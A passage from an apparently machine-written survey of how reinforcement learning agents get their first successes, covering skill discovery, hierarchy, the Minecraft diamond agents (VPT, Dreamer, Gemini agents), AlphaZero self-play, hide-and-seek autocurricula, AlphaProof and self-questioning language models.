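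The ant learned to jump and to walk along many different curves, but it didn't learn to walk in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues then trained a controller that chose a skill for 100 steps at a time. The ant had to visit five places in order, with a reward at each. The controller did better than algorithms without a hierarchy, including one with an exploration bonus. It improved further when the discriminator could use only the ant's centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where the ant went. This change relied on the researchers' knowledge that the task involved moving around.

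DIAYN's reward reaches its maximum once the discriminator can tell the skills apart perfectly. If the ant stands still with one leg raised in one skill and lowered in another, the discriminator can already do this, and walking away adds no reward. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) identify this insensitivity to distance as the reason such methods often produce nearly static skills.

METRA measures distance by the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. It trains a network φ that places each state on a kind of map, which for the ant has two dimensions. One step can move the agent at most one unit on this map. Each skill is a direction z, and a move from s to s′ earns

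r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

This is the distance the agent moved in the chosen direction. Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, and leave (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z. Unlike shaping, METRA keeps the final term, because it is meant to reward ending far from the start. Reaching a leg position three steps away can give a total reward of at most 3, while reaching a place 150 steps away can give up to 150.

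Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments, and METRA covered the most ground in most of them. It was also the only method that taught a four-legged robot and a humanoid to move around using camera images alone, although coloured floors helped the robots tell where they were. The prediction-error bonuses ICM and RND did not fully explore even the ant's surroundings. An ant has endless combinations of joint angles, so it can keep finding new states while staying in place.

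METRA's map works less well when actions are hard to undo. It bases the distance between two states on the shorter of the two journeys between them. If the agent can fall off a ledge in one step, the map places the top and the foot side by side, however long the climb back. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only movement and manipulation, not, for example, Atari games.

### Why hierarchy sometimes works

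By 2019, hierarchical agents could solve ant tasks on which other agents made almost no progress, but the reason was unclear. In these tasks, a single policy that controls the joints directly can in principle do anything a hierarchy can. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested four explanations:

- Longer decisions speed up learning, because credit passes through fewer of them.
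- Longer decisions widen exploration, because the agent keeps doing one thing for a while.
- Choices such as "go two metres left" are easier to learn from than joint forces.
- Random choices between places explore better than random joint forces.

A random walk shows how making each decision last longer could widen exploration. A walker that takes 500 steps of one unit, each in a new random direction, typically ends about 22 units from the start. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it ends about 71 units away.

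The researchers tested HIRO on Ant Maze, Ant Push and two tasks in which the ant had to push a small block to a target. HIRO normally uses ten-step decisions both when learning and when collecting experience, so they varied the two lengths separately. For learning, any length above one step was enough. For exploration, longer decisions tended to help in three of the four tasks. But HIRO often made some progress even when it chose a new goal at every step, so the length of its decisions could not explain all of its advantage.

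They then trained an ordinary agent on a mix of 30% HIRO's experience and 70% its own. This "shadow" agent controlled the joints directly and set no subgoals. It also learned from rewards added up over several steps, with three steps working best. The shadow agent did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on Ant Maze. An ordinary agent with the same multi-step rewards made almost no progress using only its own experience. The hierarchy therefore made little difference to learning once the agents had similar experience.

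Nachum and colleagues then used two simple methods to test whether an agent could explore just as well without a hierarchy. "Explore & Exploit" trains one policy on the task's reward and another to reach random nearby places. Every few steps it chooses which policy controls the ant, picking the task policy 80% of the time. "Switching Ensemble" trains five policies on the task's reward and switches between them at random. In both methods, every policy controls the joints directly and none gives instructions to another.

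Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse when the ant had to push a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse on Ant Push. Keeping each policy in control for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step. Combining the policies into one network made HIRO and both alternatives perform worse.

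This is good evidence that HIRO's main advantage on these tasks was better exploration. It is weaker evidence about tasks with very sparse rewards. In Ant Block, for example, the reward depended on the block's distance from its target, according to *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The researchers also expressed HIRO's goals as horizontal positions, which suits a walking robot. They did not test whether skills transfer to new tasks, where a hierarchy could save the ant from relearning to walk.

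According to Nachum and colleagues, the earlier paper *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) also found that exploration was a main benefit of options in grid worlds, but that this required specially designed options and extensive knowledge of the task. Most of the other gains came from replaying old experience, which an ordinary agent can do too.

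### Skills that get in the way

Suppose the agent in the 20-move task keeps its four basic actions and gains four useless skills. It now has eight choices at every step. If it chooses at random, it is half as likely to pick the right action each time, so the correct sequence becomes about a million times less likely.

Sahni, Tejani and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Compose Skills*, saw a similar problem in a game like Pac-Man. They trained six skills, for collecting or avoiding objects of three colours, and offered them to an agent alongside its basic moves. The agent did worse on every task than one that learned from scratch, probably because it had more actions to choose from. Another agent could use only the relevant skills, one at a time. It failed completely when it had to avoid two enemies at once, because running from one could take it towards the other. The researchers' own method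 blended the outputs of the skills and learned faster than training from scratch, but it learned almost nothing when they gave it skills for irrelevant objects. (Whether language models can combine old skills in new ways is a separate question.)

Skills can also be useful at one stage of a task and inadequate at another. In the 2018 experiments with HIRO, Nachum and colleagues trained the lower-level policy for two million steps and then froze it. This worked better than full HIRO in a task where the ant gathered apples and avoided bombs, but worse on the harder navigation tasks, which needed different movements at different stages.

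Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama analysed the problem mathematically for sparse-reward tasks in which actions have fixed results. They showed that skills help less when solutions contain fewer repeated patterns and so are harder to compress. Fixed sequences of actions, like the five-move skills in the example, can even make learning worse. They also found that skills help exploration more than they help learning from existing experience, which agrees with the ant experiments.

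### One hard goal

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) found in *A Single Goal is All You Need* that skills can appear without a hierarchy, subgoals, demonstrations or any reward. They gave a simulated robot arm one observation of the desired result, such as a peg in a hole, and had it pursue that goal in every attempt. A later study compared this method, SGCRL, with RND in a maze with a noisy television.

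The method uses two networks. One encodes the current state and action as a list of numbers, φ(s, a), and the other encodes a possible future state f as another list, ψ(f). Training makes the product φ(s, a) · ψ(f) large if f came later in the same attempt and small if f came from elsewhere in the data. The product therefore estimates how much more likely than usual the action is to lead to f. The policy learns to choose actions that give a high product when f is the goal. Like hindsight relabelling, this lets the agent learn from failed attempts.

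The researchers tested three tasks with the arm and one spiral maze. In each arm task, a random policy had no success in 600,000 attempts, which suggests a success rate below about one in 200,000. SGCRL first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts at putting a lid on a box, 9,329 at moving a block to another bin, and 15,895 at inserting the peg. The arm learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and then to pick it up before it first reached the goal.

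Using only the hard goal worked considerably better in all four tasks than using a range of easy, medium and hard goals supplied by a person. When other algorithms pursued a single goal, most rarely reached it, including one that received a detailed reward for progress. A method that generated its own subgoals had some success, but only in the spiral maze.

Liu and colleagues said they could not explain why their method explored so well. When they replaced the two networks with one that took the state, action and goal together, the method stopped exploring effectively. It also did worse when they trained the policy to reach only the hard goal, so learning about other goals helped, even though the agent never pursued them while collecting data. In another maze, they gave the agent a goal it could not reach. The agent headed towards the goal, got stuck, and left much of the maze unexplored.

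## A diamond in Minecraft: human examples, milestones and learned world models

The simulated ants and robot arms learned from their own experience, but an agent can also get its first success by copying someone who can already do the task. The video game Minecraft is useful for judging how much copying helps, because researchers have trained agents to find a diamond there both with and without human examples. The player explores a randomly generated world of blocks, breaks blocks for materials and turns the materials into tools. Diamonds are rare and lie deep underground.

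### The twelve items

A player normally collects twelve items in roughly this order: a log, planks, sticks, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. Each pickaxe lets the player mine the material for the next. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 actions per second.

Random play usually fails at the first item, a log. To get one by hand, the player has to hold down the attack button for three seconds, or 60 actions in a row. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a random policy already facing a tree has a 1 in 2^60 chance of doing this. A player who pressed the button at random half the time would wait about 3.7 billion years, on average, for 60 presses in a row. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner,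 Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower chance, about 10^−560, assuming 25 equally likely actions and a block that takes 400 steps to break.

### Learning from other people's videos

Many people post videos of themselves playing Minecraft, but the videos do not record which keys they pressed. Baker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, filled in the missing actions as follows:

1. They paid contractors to play the game, and recorded the screen, keyboard and mouse for 1,962 hours.
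2. They trained a network, the inverse dynamics model, to infer each action from the frames before and after it. Later frames make this fairly easy. If the inventory opens in the next frame, for example, the player has probably just pressed the inventory key. The network reached 90.6% accuracy on keypresses in recordings it had not trained on.
3. They found about 270,000 hours of video online and filtered out other game modes and cluttered screens, which left about 70,000 hours.
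4. They labelled these videos with the inferred actions and trained a policy to predict each action from the earlier frames alone. Training a policy to copy recorded actions is called behavioural cloning.

The cloned policy could chop down trees, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors, and it got no further along the chain. After Baker and colleagues trained it further on videos of people starting a new game, it made 2.5 times as many crafting tables, but the researchers saw no new behaviour.

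The agent then trained with rewards in ten-minute episodes. It earned 1 point for a crafting table or a stone pickaxe, 4 for an iron pickaxe, 8/3 for each diamond and 8 for a diamond pickaxe, the next item after the diamond. Materials needed in bulk earned less, such as 1/8 of a point per log for up to eight logs. Even with these milestones, rewards could be far apart, since people often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. Pursuing one milestone could also make a later one harder to reach. The quickest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind, but the agent needs the table again to make a stone pickaxe.

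The result depended heavily on the starting policy:

| Starting policy | Result of reward training |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost no reward; a few sticks from broken leaves, but no reliable logs |
| Cloned from all the videos | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| Cloned further on early-game videos | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamond in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
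| The same, without the safeguard described below | Only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

People with the same goal obtained an iron pickaxe, a diamond and a diamond pickaxe in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes.

The first three runs used the same game and milestone rewards, so their different results are strong evidence that the first successes came from imitation, although each result comes from a single run. The second run stopped at the iron ingot, and Baker and colleagues think this was because the cloned policy was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials. The early-game videos may have helped by making rare behaviours a little more common, even though no new behaviours were visible before reward training.

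### Keeping the human habits

Reward training can erase a skill before the agent gets any reward for using it. An agent trained to imitate people may have some tendency to make a wooden pickaxe once it has a crafting table. But while it is still learning to collect logs, it gets no reward for that tendency, and updates to the shared network can erase it.

Baker and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty, which pulled the policy back towards the cloned one:

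L = ρ · KL(π_pre, π)

π_pre is the cloned policy, which stays fixed, and π is the policy in training. The KL term measures how far apart their action probabilities are. The weight ρ began at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training, so it ended at about 0.027. Early in training, the penalty kept the agent close to the behaviour it had learned from humans, and as the weight shrank, the agent could depart further from it.

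The penalty replaced the usual bonus for acting randomly. When an agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, the penalty pushes it towards what a person might do instead of towards random key presses. In Minecraft, human-like behaviour is far more likely to lead to something new.

Without the penalty, the agent learned to obtain only the four items that the cloned policy already could, and progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, which fits the explanation that it had forgotten the later skills. The penalty also prevents large, damaging updates early in training. Baker and colleagues had to lower the learning rate for the run without it, because at the normal rate that agent did not learn to collect logs. The comparison therefore shows that the penalty mattered, but does not fully separate its effect on forgetting from its effect on early updates.

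This approach was expensive. Training the largest cloned policy took nine days on 720 graphics processors (GPUs), and the reward training took another six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 ordinary processors. The agent played for roughly 200,000 hours in that time. The human labels cost less, about $40,000 for the 1,962 hours. Baker and colleagues estimated that 100 hours, costing about $2,000, would have been enough for most of their results.

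### Practising in a predicted world

Hafner and colleagues trained an agent called Dreamer 3 without any human play. It learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and uses those predictions for practice:

1. The agent plays the real game and stores what happens.
2. The world model learns to compress each observation into a short code. It then learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will end.
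3. Starting from stored moments, the policy acts inside the model's predictions for about 16 steps, less than a second of game time.
4. Another network, the critic, estimates how much reward would follow after those steps. The policy learns to favour actions that lead to more predicted reward.
5. The agent returns to the real game with the improved policy and collects more experience.

Practice of this kind makes better use of rare successes but still depends on them. The reward predictor starts by predicting zero everywhere and learns from rewards the agent has earned in the real game. The agent is therefore unlikely to receive much reward in imagined play for an item it has never obtained.

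The agent received 1 point for each of the twelve items, once per episode, with small adjustments for gaining or losing health. It discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward 5,000 steps (about four minutes) away counted for only about three ten-millionths of its value. If the diamond had been the only reward, it would have had almost no influence on what the agent did at the start of an episode. The milestones gave the agent earlier rewards to aim for.

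Hafner and colleagues also made the game easier to explore. They used an existing research version of Minecraft in which the agent can craft an item with a single action instead of dragging materials around a menu with the mouse. They reduced the controls to 25 actions and kept the jump key pressed for longer. Most importantly, they made blocks break within a few steps. If a log takes three steps, an agent that faces a tree and chooses among 25 actions at random will succeed on average once in 15,625 tries, which is often enough to happen many times in 100 million steps.

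They argued that holding a button for hundreds of steps is not what makes Minecraft interesting, and that an agent could not discover it "without priors of how humans use computers". The choice seems reasonable for a study of long-term learning, but it removes the obstacle that stopped VPT when it was trained with reward from random weights.

In all ten training runs, the agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Each run used one GPU for nine days. Even at the end of training, however, the agents obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023). VPT obtained one in almost 20% of episodes, despite a harder version of the game and shorter episodes, but it used far more play and computing power.

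The earlier version also compares Dreamer with three algorithms that do not use a world model. In the same altered game, with the same milestones, Dreamer earned an average of 9.1 points per episode. IMPALA earned 7.1, Rainbow 6.3 and PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, 5.1. The strongest of the three reached the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. Agents could therefore obtain the early items without a world model, though Dreamer's world model seems to have enabled it to find diamonds.

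Whether Dreamer 3 learned from "reward alone" depends on what the phrase excludes. It had no human recordings and no curriculum that adjusted to its progress, and its policy learned entirely from rewards and its own experience. But as with shaping, some of the knowledge came from the designers, who used what they knew about the game to choose the milestones and changed the controls so that random actions could reach the first one.

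### Learning from recordings without playing

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) returned to human examples. Its agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of the contractors' recordings, including their keypresses and mouse movements, without practising in the game. This approach could suit a robot that might damage itself or its surroundings if it learned by trial and error.

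The researchers first trained a world model to predict the video from the recorded actions. They then trained it to copy the players' actions and to recognise rewards for 20 small tasks, such as mining iron ore or making a furnace. Finally, they improved the policy with reward training inside the world model, using a penalty to keep it close to the one learned from the players. Imagined play began from moments in the recordings, so the agent could start from places that had taken people many minutes to reach.

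The world model was accurate enough for a person playing inside it to complete 14 of 16 test tasks. However, its memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes changed when they should not have.

During testing, the agent used the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls in the real game. It also followed a sequence of instructions that the researchers had written, beginning with collecting logs and making planks and ending with mining diamonds. The milestones therefore served as instructions as well as rewards. The researchers tested several versions in 1,000 hour-long episodes each. These are the percentages of episodes in which they obtained each item:

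| Item | VPT, cloning only | Cloning from scratch | World model and cloning, no instructions | World model and cloning | Full Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 92.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 91.6 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Sticks | 52.6 | 95.0 | 90.1 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 90.6 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 77.3 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
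| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 77.4 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 38.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 22.0 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 28.0 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The VPT column shows the policy cloned from early-game videos, before any reward training. It never made a wooden pickaxe in 1,000 hours of play, yet reward training from a policy of this kind eventually led to diamonds. That training had over a million episodes to find rare successes, and each item the policy learned to obtain made the next one more likely. The cloned policy's failure over 1,000 hours was therefore poor evidence that later items were out of reach.

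Most of Dreamer 4's progress along the chain came from imitation. Before any reward training, the cloned policy made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes when it had both the world model and instructions. The rate was 0.1% without the instructions, and 0.6% with the instructions but no world model. Starting from Gemma 3, a model trained on text and images, instead of the world model gave 11.2%, so general knowledge could replace some of what the agent learned from predicting Minecraft videos.

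Reward training inside the world model then raised the success rate for iron pickaxes to 29.0%. It also cut the average time to get the pickaxe in successful episodes from 17.0 minutes to 13.3.

The evidence about diamonds is weaker, because 0.7% is only seven episodes. If the cloned policy had gone from an iron pickaxe to a diamond as often as the full agent did, it would have found about four diamonds, but it found none. This suggests that reward training improved the final search as well as the earlier steps, though the numbers are too small to be sure. Zero successes in 1,000 episodes is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

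### Where the first successes came from

Milestone rewards were not enough to start learning in the ordinary game, where VPT's agent with random weights received them and still could not collect logs reliably. The algorithm is probably not the main reason, because VPT's reward training used a variant of PPO, and PPO itself collected about five items per episode in Hafner and colleagues' altered game. The two experiments also differed in what the agent could see and how long episodes lasted, but the easier controls most likely explain how Dreamer 3 got its first log.

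The milestones then led the agent from one item to the next. Their exact contribution is harder to measure because every algorithm in the Dreamer 3 comparison received them. However, the results for the other three algorithms show that the early successes did not come from the world model.

VPT and Dreamer 4 both got their first examples of success from human players. VPT then needed an enormous amount of practice in the real game to turn weak imitation into a reliable skill. Dreamer 4 needed no practice in the real game, but it had accurate records of the players' actions, instructions to follow and a simulator good enough to practise in. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* compares Dreamer 4's training to that of language models, which also learn from human data before practising on sequences they generate themselves.

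### Results from 2026

Researchers continue to combine these approaches. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) trains a controller for the diamond task with a world model, reward and behavioural cloning. *EviCraft* (2026), a test of six models, treats the diamond as an intermediate goal, the 11th of 22 milestones. An agent in this test can sometimes skip a step by finding an item in a village chest.

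A general-purpose language model can now get a diamond without any reward training on the task. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes four agents that started with nothing in a new world. Within two hours they had iron tools and diamonds. After 27 hours and 14 minutes they defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, at a cost of about $520 at the model's introductory prices.

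The agents wrote short programs using Mineflayer, a software library with commands for walking to a place, digging a block or crafting an item, so they did not have to discover how to hold down a mouse button. The programs returned text, so the agents did not need to interpret images either. Their instructions contained no strategy for the game, and none of their programs looked anything up online, so their knowledge of what to collect and in what order probably came from the model's earlier training.

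The agents still had to learn from failure. They died 605 times, 69 of those to the dragon, and recorded what went wrong in notes that the whole team could read. About 21 hours into the run, one agent realised that crystals on top of tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, and found it could reach them by stacking dirt. The others could use this as soon as they read about it, without first having to discover it themselves and be rewarded for it.

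## Go and hide-and-seek: opponents that keep success within reach

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the strongest counterexample to the view that reward alone struggles to produce new behaviour. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting from a network with random parameters. It knew the rules, and it received one reward at the end of each game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It did not have the human videos, milestones or easier controls that the Minecraft agents used to get past their first obstacles.

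*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. It took less than two hours to overtake the champion shogi program Elmo, and eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Once fully trained, it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. It had also discovered for itself the 12 chess openings people play most often.

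The training was quick only because 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, generated games in parallel. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports about 44 million games in nine hours for chess. A single chip would have taken about five years to generate that many.

### An opponent of equal strength

In Go, a player that faces a copy of itself wins half its games, however badly both play. Two chess players that move at random draw many of their games, but one occasionally checkmates the other. The winner earns 1 and the loser −1, so even the earliest games contain both successes and failures to learn from. The first successes still come from chance, but the rules of the game make them common.

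Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, show how much the choice of opponent matters. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, a player rated D points below its opponent scores on average

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game. A beginner rated 2,000 points below a champion would score about one point in 100,000 games. Against an opponent only 100 points stronger, the same beginner would score 36 points in 100 games. AlphaZero always played against its latest network, so its opponent improved whenever it did, and it never had to face the whole 2,000-point gap at once.

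### What the search adds

AlphaZero does not simply play the move its network prefers. The network takes a position and gives a probability p for each move and a value v, its estimate of the final result. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then uses these numbers to look ahead:

1. Starting from the current position, the search follows a line of moves. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried.
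2. At the end of the line, the network estimates the value of the new position. The search adds this estimate to its averages for the moves that led there.
3. After many such lines, the program chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one.

Let π be the share of the search that went to each move, and z the result of the game. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

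(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the move probabilities towards the search's probabilities. The last term keeps the parameters small.

Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 1%, but the search keeps finding checkmate in the lines that follow it. The search might then spend 60% of its effort on the sacrifice, and training would pull the network's probability towards 60%. A plain policy-gradient learner would play the sacrifice in only about 1 in 100 such positions, and would then have to win the game to be rewarded for it. Even then, the reward would be spread over every move in the game.

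The search therefore provides examples that the policy would seldom produce, one for every position instead of one result per game. Early in training the network's value estimates are meaningless, so the search probably helps first near the end of games, where it can reach checkmate. Once the network can judge those positions reliably, the search can aim for them from a few moves earlier.

This requires an exact simulator, in which the program can try a move and take it back. What the program learns also doesn't transfer between games. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

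### Forts, ramps and surfing

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment used competition without tree search. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, placed one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

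Each hide-and-seek episode lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 40%, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned 1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Agents lost 10 points for straying too far from the play area, but they earned no reward for touching a box or ramp.

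The teams went through six stages:

1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them to make shelters.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to jump into the shelters.
4. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto it and "surfed" to the shelter. The simulator allowed an agent to push itself along while holding the box it stood on.
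6. The hiders locked all the boxes before building.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Each new strategy changed which actions earned reward for the other team. A seeker gains little from climbing a ramp while the hiders are in the open, but once the hiders are behind walls, a seeker that accidentally jumps over one earns reward immediately.

The two teams in hide-and-seek have different tasks, so the rules don't guarantee even odds. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams ran out of time. But the reward came at every step, so even a little more time could benefit hiders who stayed hidden or seekers who kept a hider in view.

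The process also depended on scale and on the design of the environment. With the standard settings, the agents took 132 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps, to reach the fourth stage. Runs with much smaller batches of experience never reached it. Fewer stages appeared when the researchers varied the layout less, and they doubted that a seventh stage was possible in the game.

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the same space using only novelty bonuses. When the bonus counted only box positions, a single agent moved around and shifted boxes often. When it also counted the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, the boxes moved much less. Random network distillation did slightly better than counting full observations. Novelty bonuses therefore worked best when a person had chosen which details mattered, which was not necessary with competition. Movement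 is a crude measure of useful behaviour, though, because a hider in a good shelter benefits from staying still.

The researchers then gave the hide-and-seek agents five new tasks. The agents learned three of these somewhat better than agents that started from scratch or had been trained to seek novelty. On a task that required building a shelter, they learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though hiders had spent hundreds of millions of episodes building shelters. Competition had led the agents to build shelters, but they could not easily reuse that skill in a new task.

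### The view that reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) draw a much broader conclusion from results like these. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception, language, social intelligence and imitation, all serve to earn an agent as much reward as possible from its environment. A squirrel that has to eat through the winter, for example, needs to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep rivals away. On this view, a designer does not need a separate goal for each ability, because a rich environment makes all of them useful. Silver and colleagues add that agents learning by trial and error could acquire most or all of these abilities, and that powerful agents of this kind could amount to general intelligence.

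Silver and Richard Sutton, his co-author on the paper, have since described the experience they think such agents will need. The agents would learn over long streams of activity instead of short exchanges, and would act on the world as well as talk to people. Their rewards would come from the effects of their actions, not from a person judging the actions beforehand. Silver has founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this idea. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a planned "superlearner" that would discover everything from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs through its own experience, with no pre-training. They are investors describing an ambition, so their account is not evidence that the approach works.

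The hypothesis makes two claims: that an agent which maximised reward in a rich world would need these abilities, and that it could acquire them through trial and error. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, disputes the first claim, arguing that reward maximisation cannot explain many of the activities on the list, and that the idea repeats the errors of radical behaviourism and of economic models of people as pure maximisers. The bootstrapping problem casts doubt on the second claim. A defender can reply that a rich environment also contains easy rewards, such as a beetle that an animal may be able to catch before it can catch a rabbit.

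That reply works only where easier rewards exist and lead towards the harder ones. Most tasks have no opponent that the learner can beat half the time at every stage of learning. Curing a disease, for example, is no easier for a beginner. Turning a task into a contest gets learning started only if beginners already differ in ways that affect the score. If two learners race to open the 20-position lock with hidden positions, every round is a draw until one of them opens it, and the chance of that in the first round is about one in 524,000.

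### AlphaProof: practising on variants

Mathematics has no natural opponent, but a computer can reliably verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, adapted AlphaZero's design to this setting. They point out that every game of chess starts from the same position, from which self-play can reach all the others. A system that learns to prove theorems, by contrast, needs someone to supply the starting points.

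The AlphaProof system began with human knowledge. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 proof steps from a human-written Lean library. A language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into 80 million formal statements. Bad translations were still useful, because AlphaProof could try to disprove a statement as well as prove it.

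AlphaProof learned only from successful proofs and disproofs, so it needed a steady supply of problems within reach. A program called the matchmaker gave priority to new problems and to those AlphaProof had solved on some recent attempts but not others. It gave less priority to problems that AlphaProof always proved or never solved. After repeated failures, the matchmaker allowed a longer search.

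When a problem remained unsolved, AlphaProof built a set of exercises around it. A language model wrote simpler versions, generalisations, possible intermediate results and related problems, and the most promising of these became starting points for more. This produced hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem. AlphaProof then trained on the variants and the original together, so solving an easier variant could improve its chances of solving the original.

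Hubert and colleagues tested this on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam competition for undergraduates:

| Method and average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

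These figures don't separate the benefit of variants from that of extra computing. Increasing the search 360-fold added 10.5 percentage points on the Olympiad problems. At that rate, the further thousandfold increase would have added about 12 points by itself, compared with the 14.6 that AlphaProof gained using variants. But search might not have kept improving at that rate.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Combinatorics was also its weakest subject on past Olympiad problems, where it solved 20.3%, compared with more than 70% in algebra and number theory. The main reward training had already used about 80,000 TPU-days, and translating the problems had used another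 100,000.

### Models that set their own problems

AlphaProof relied on a million problems written by people. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid using human-written problems by having one language model both write and solve programming problems. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. When the program is missing, the model gets several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python runs the code to check that the problem is valid and the answer is right.

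For solving a problem, the model earns 1 or 0. For setting one, it earns

- 0 if the solver always succeeds or never does;
- 1 minus the solver's success rate otherwise.

If the solver succeeds on four of eight attempts at a problem, the reward for that problem is 0.5. If it succeeds once, the reward is 0.875, but if it never succeeds, the reward is zero. The highest rewards therefore go to problems that the model can only just solve, and there is no reward for problems on which every attempt would get the same score.

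Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The training raised the average score of a seven-billion-parameter model, already specialised in code, from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests. The trained model's overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected.

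"Zero" refers to the data used in this stage. The model had already learned from large amounts of human text and code, and the results depended on how much. Code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall, and the smallest appeared to level off on tasks like those it had practised. A general-purpose Llama model gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-made problems.

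*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to questions without a program to check the answers. One copy of a base model writes mathematics questions and another tries to answer them. The system treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The questioner gets the highest reward when half of the solver's answers agree with the most common one, in an attempt to recreate the even odds of self-play.

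Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a model with four billion parameters. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, but fell to 34.6 by the tenth.

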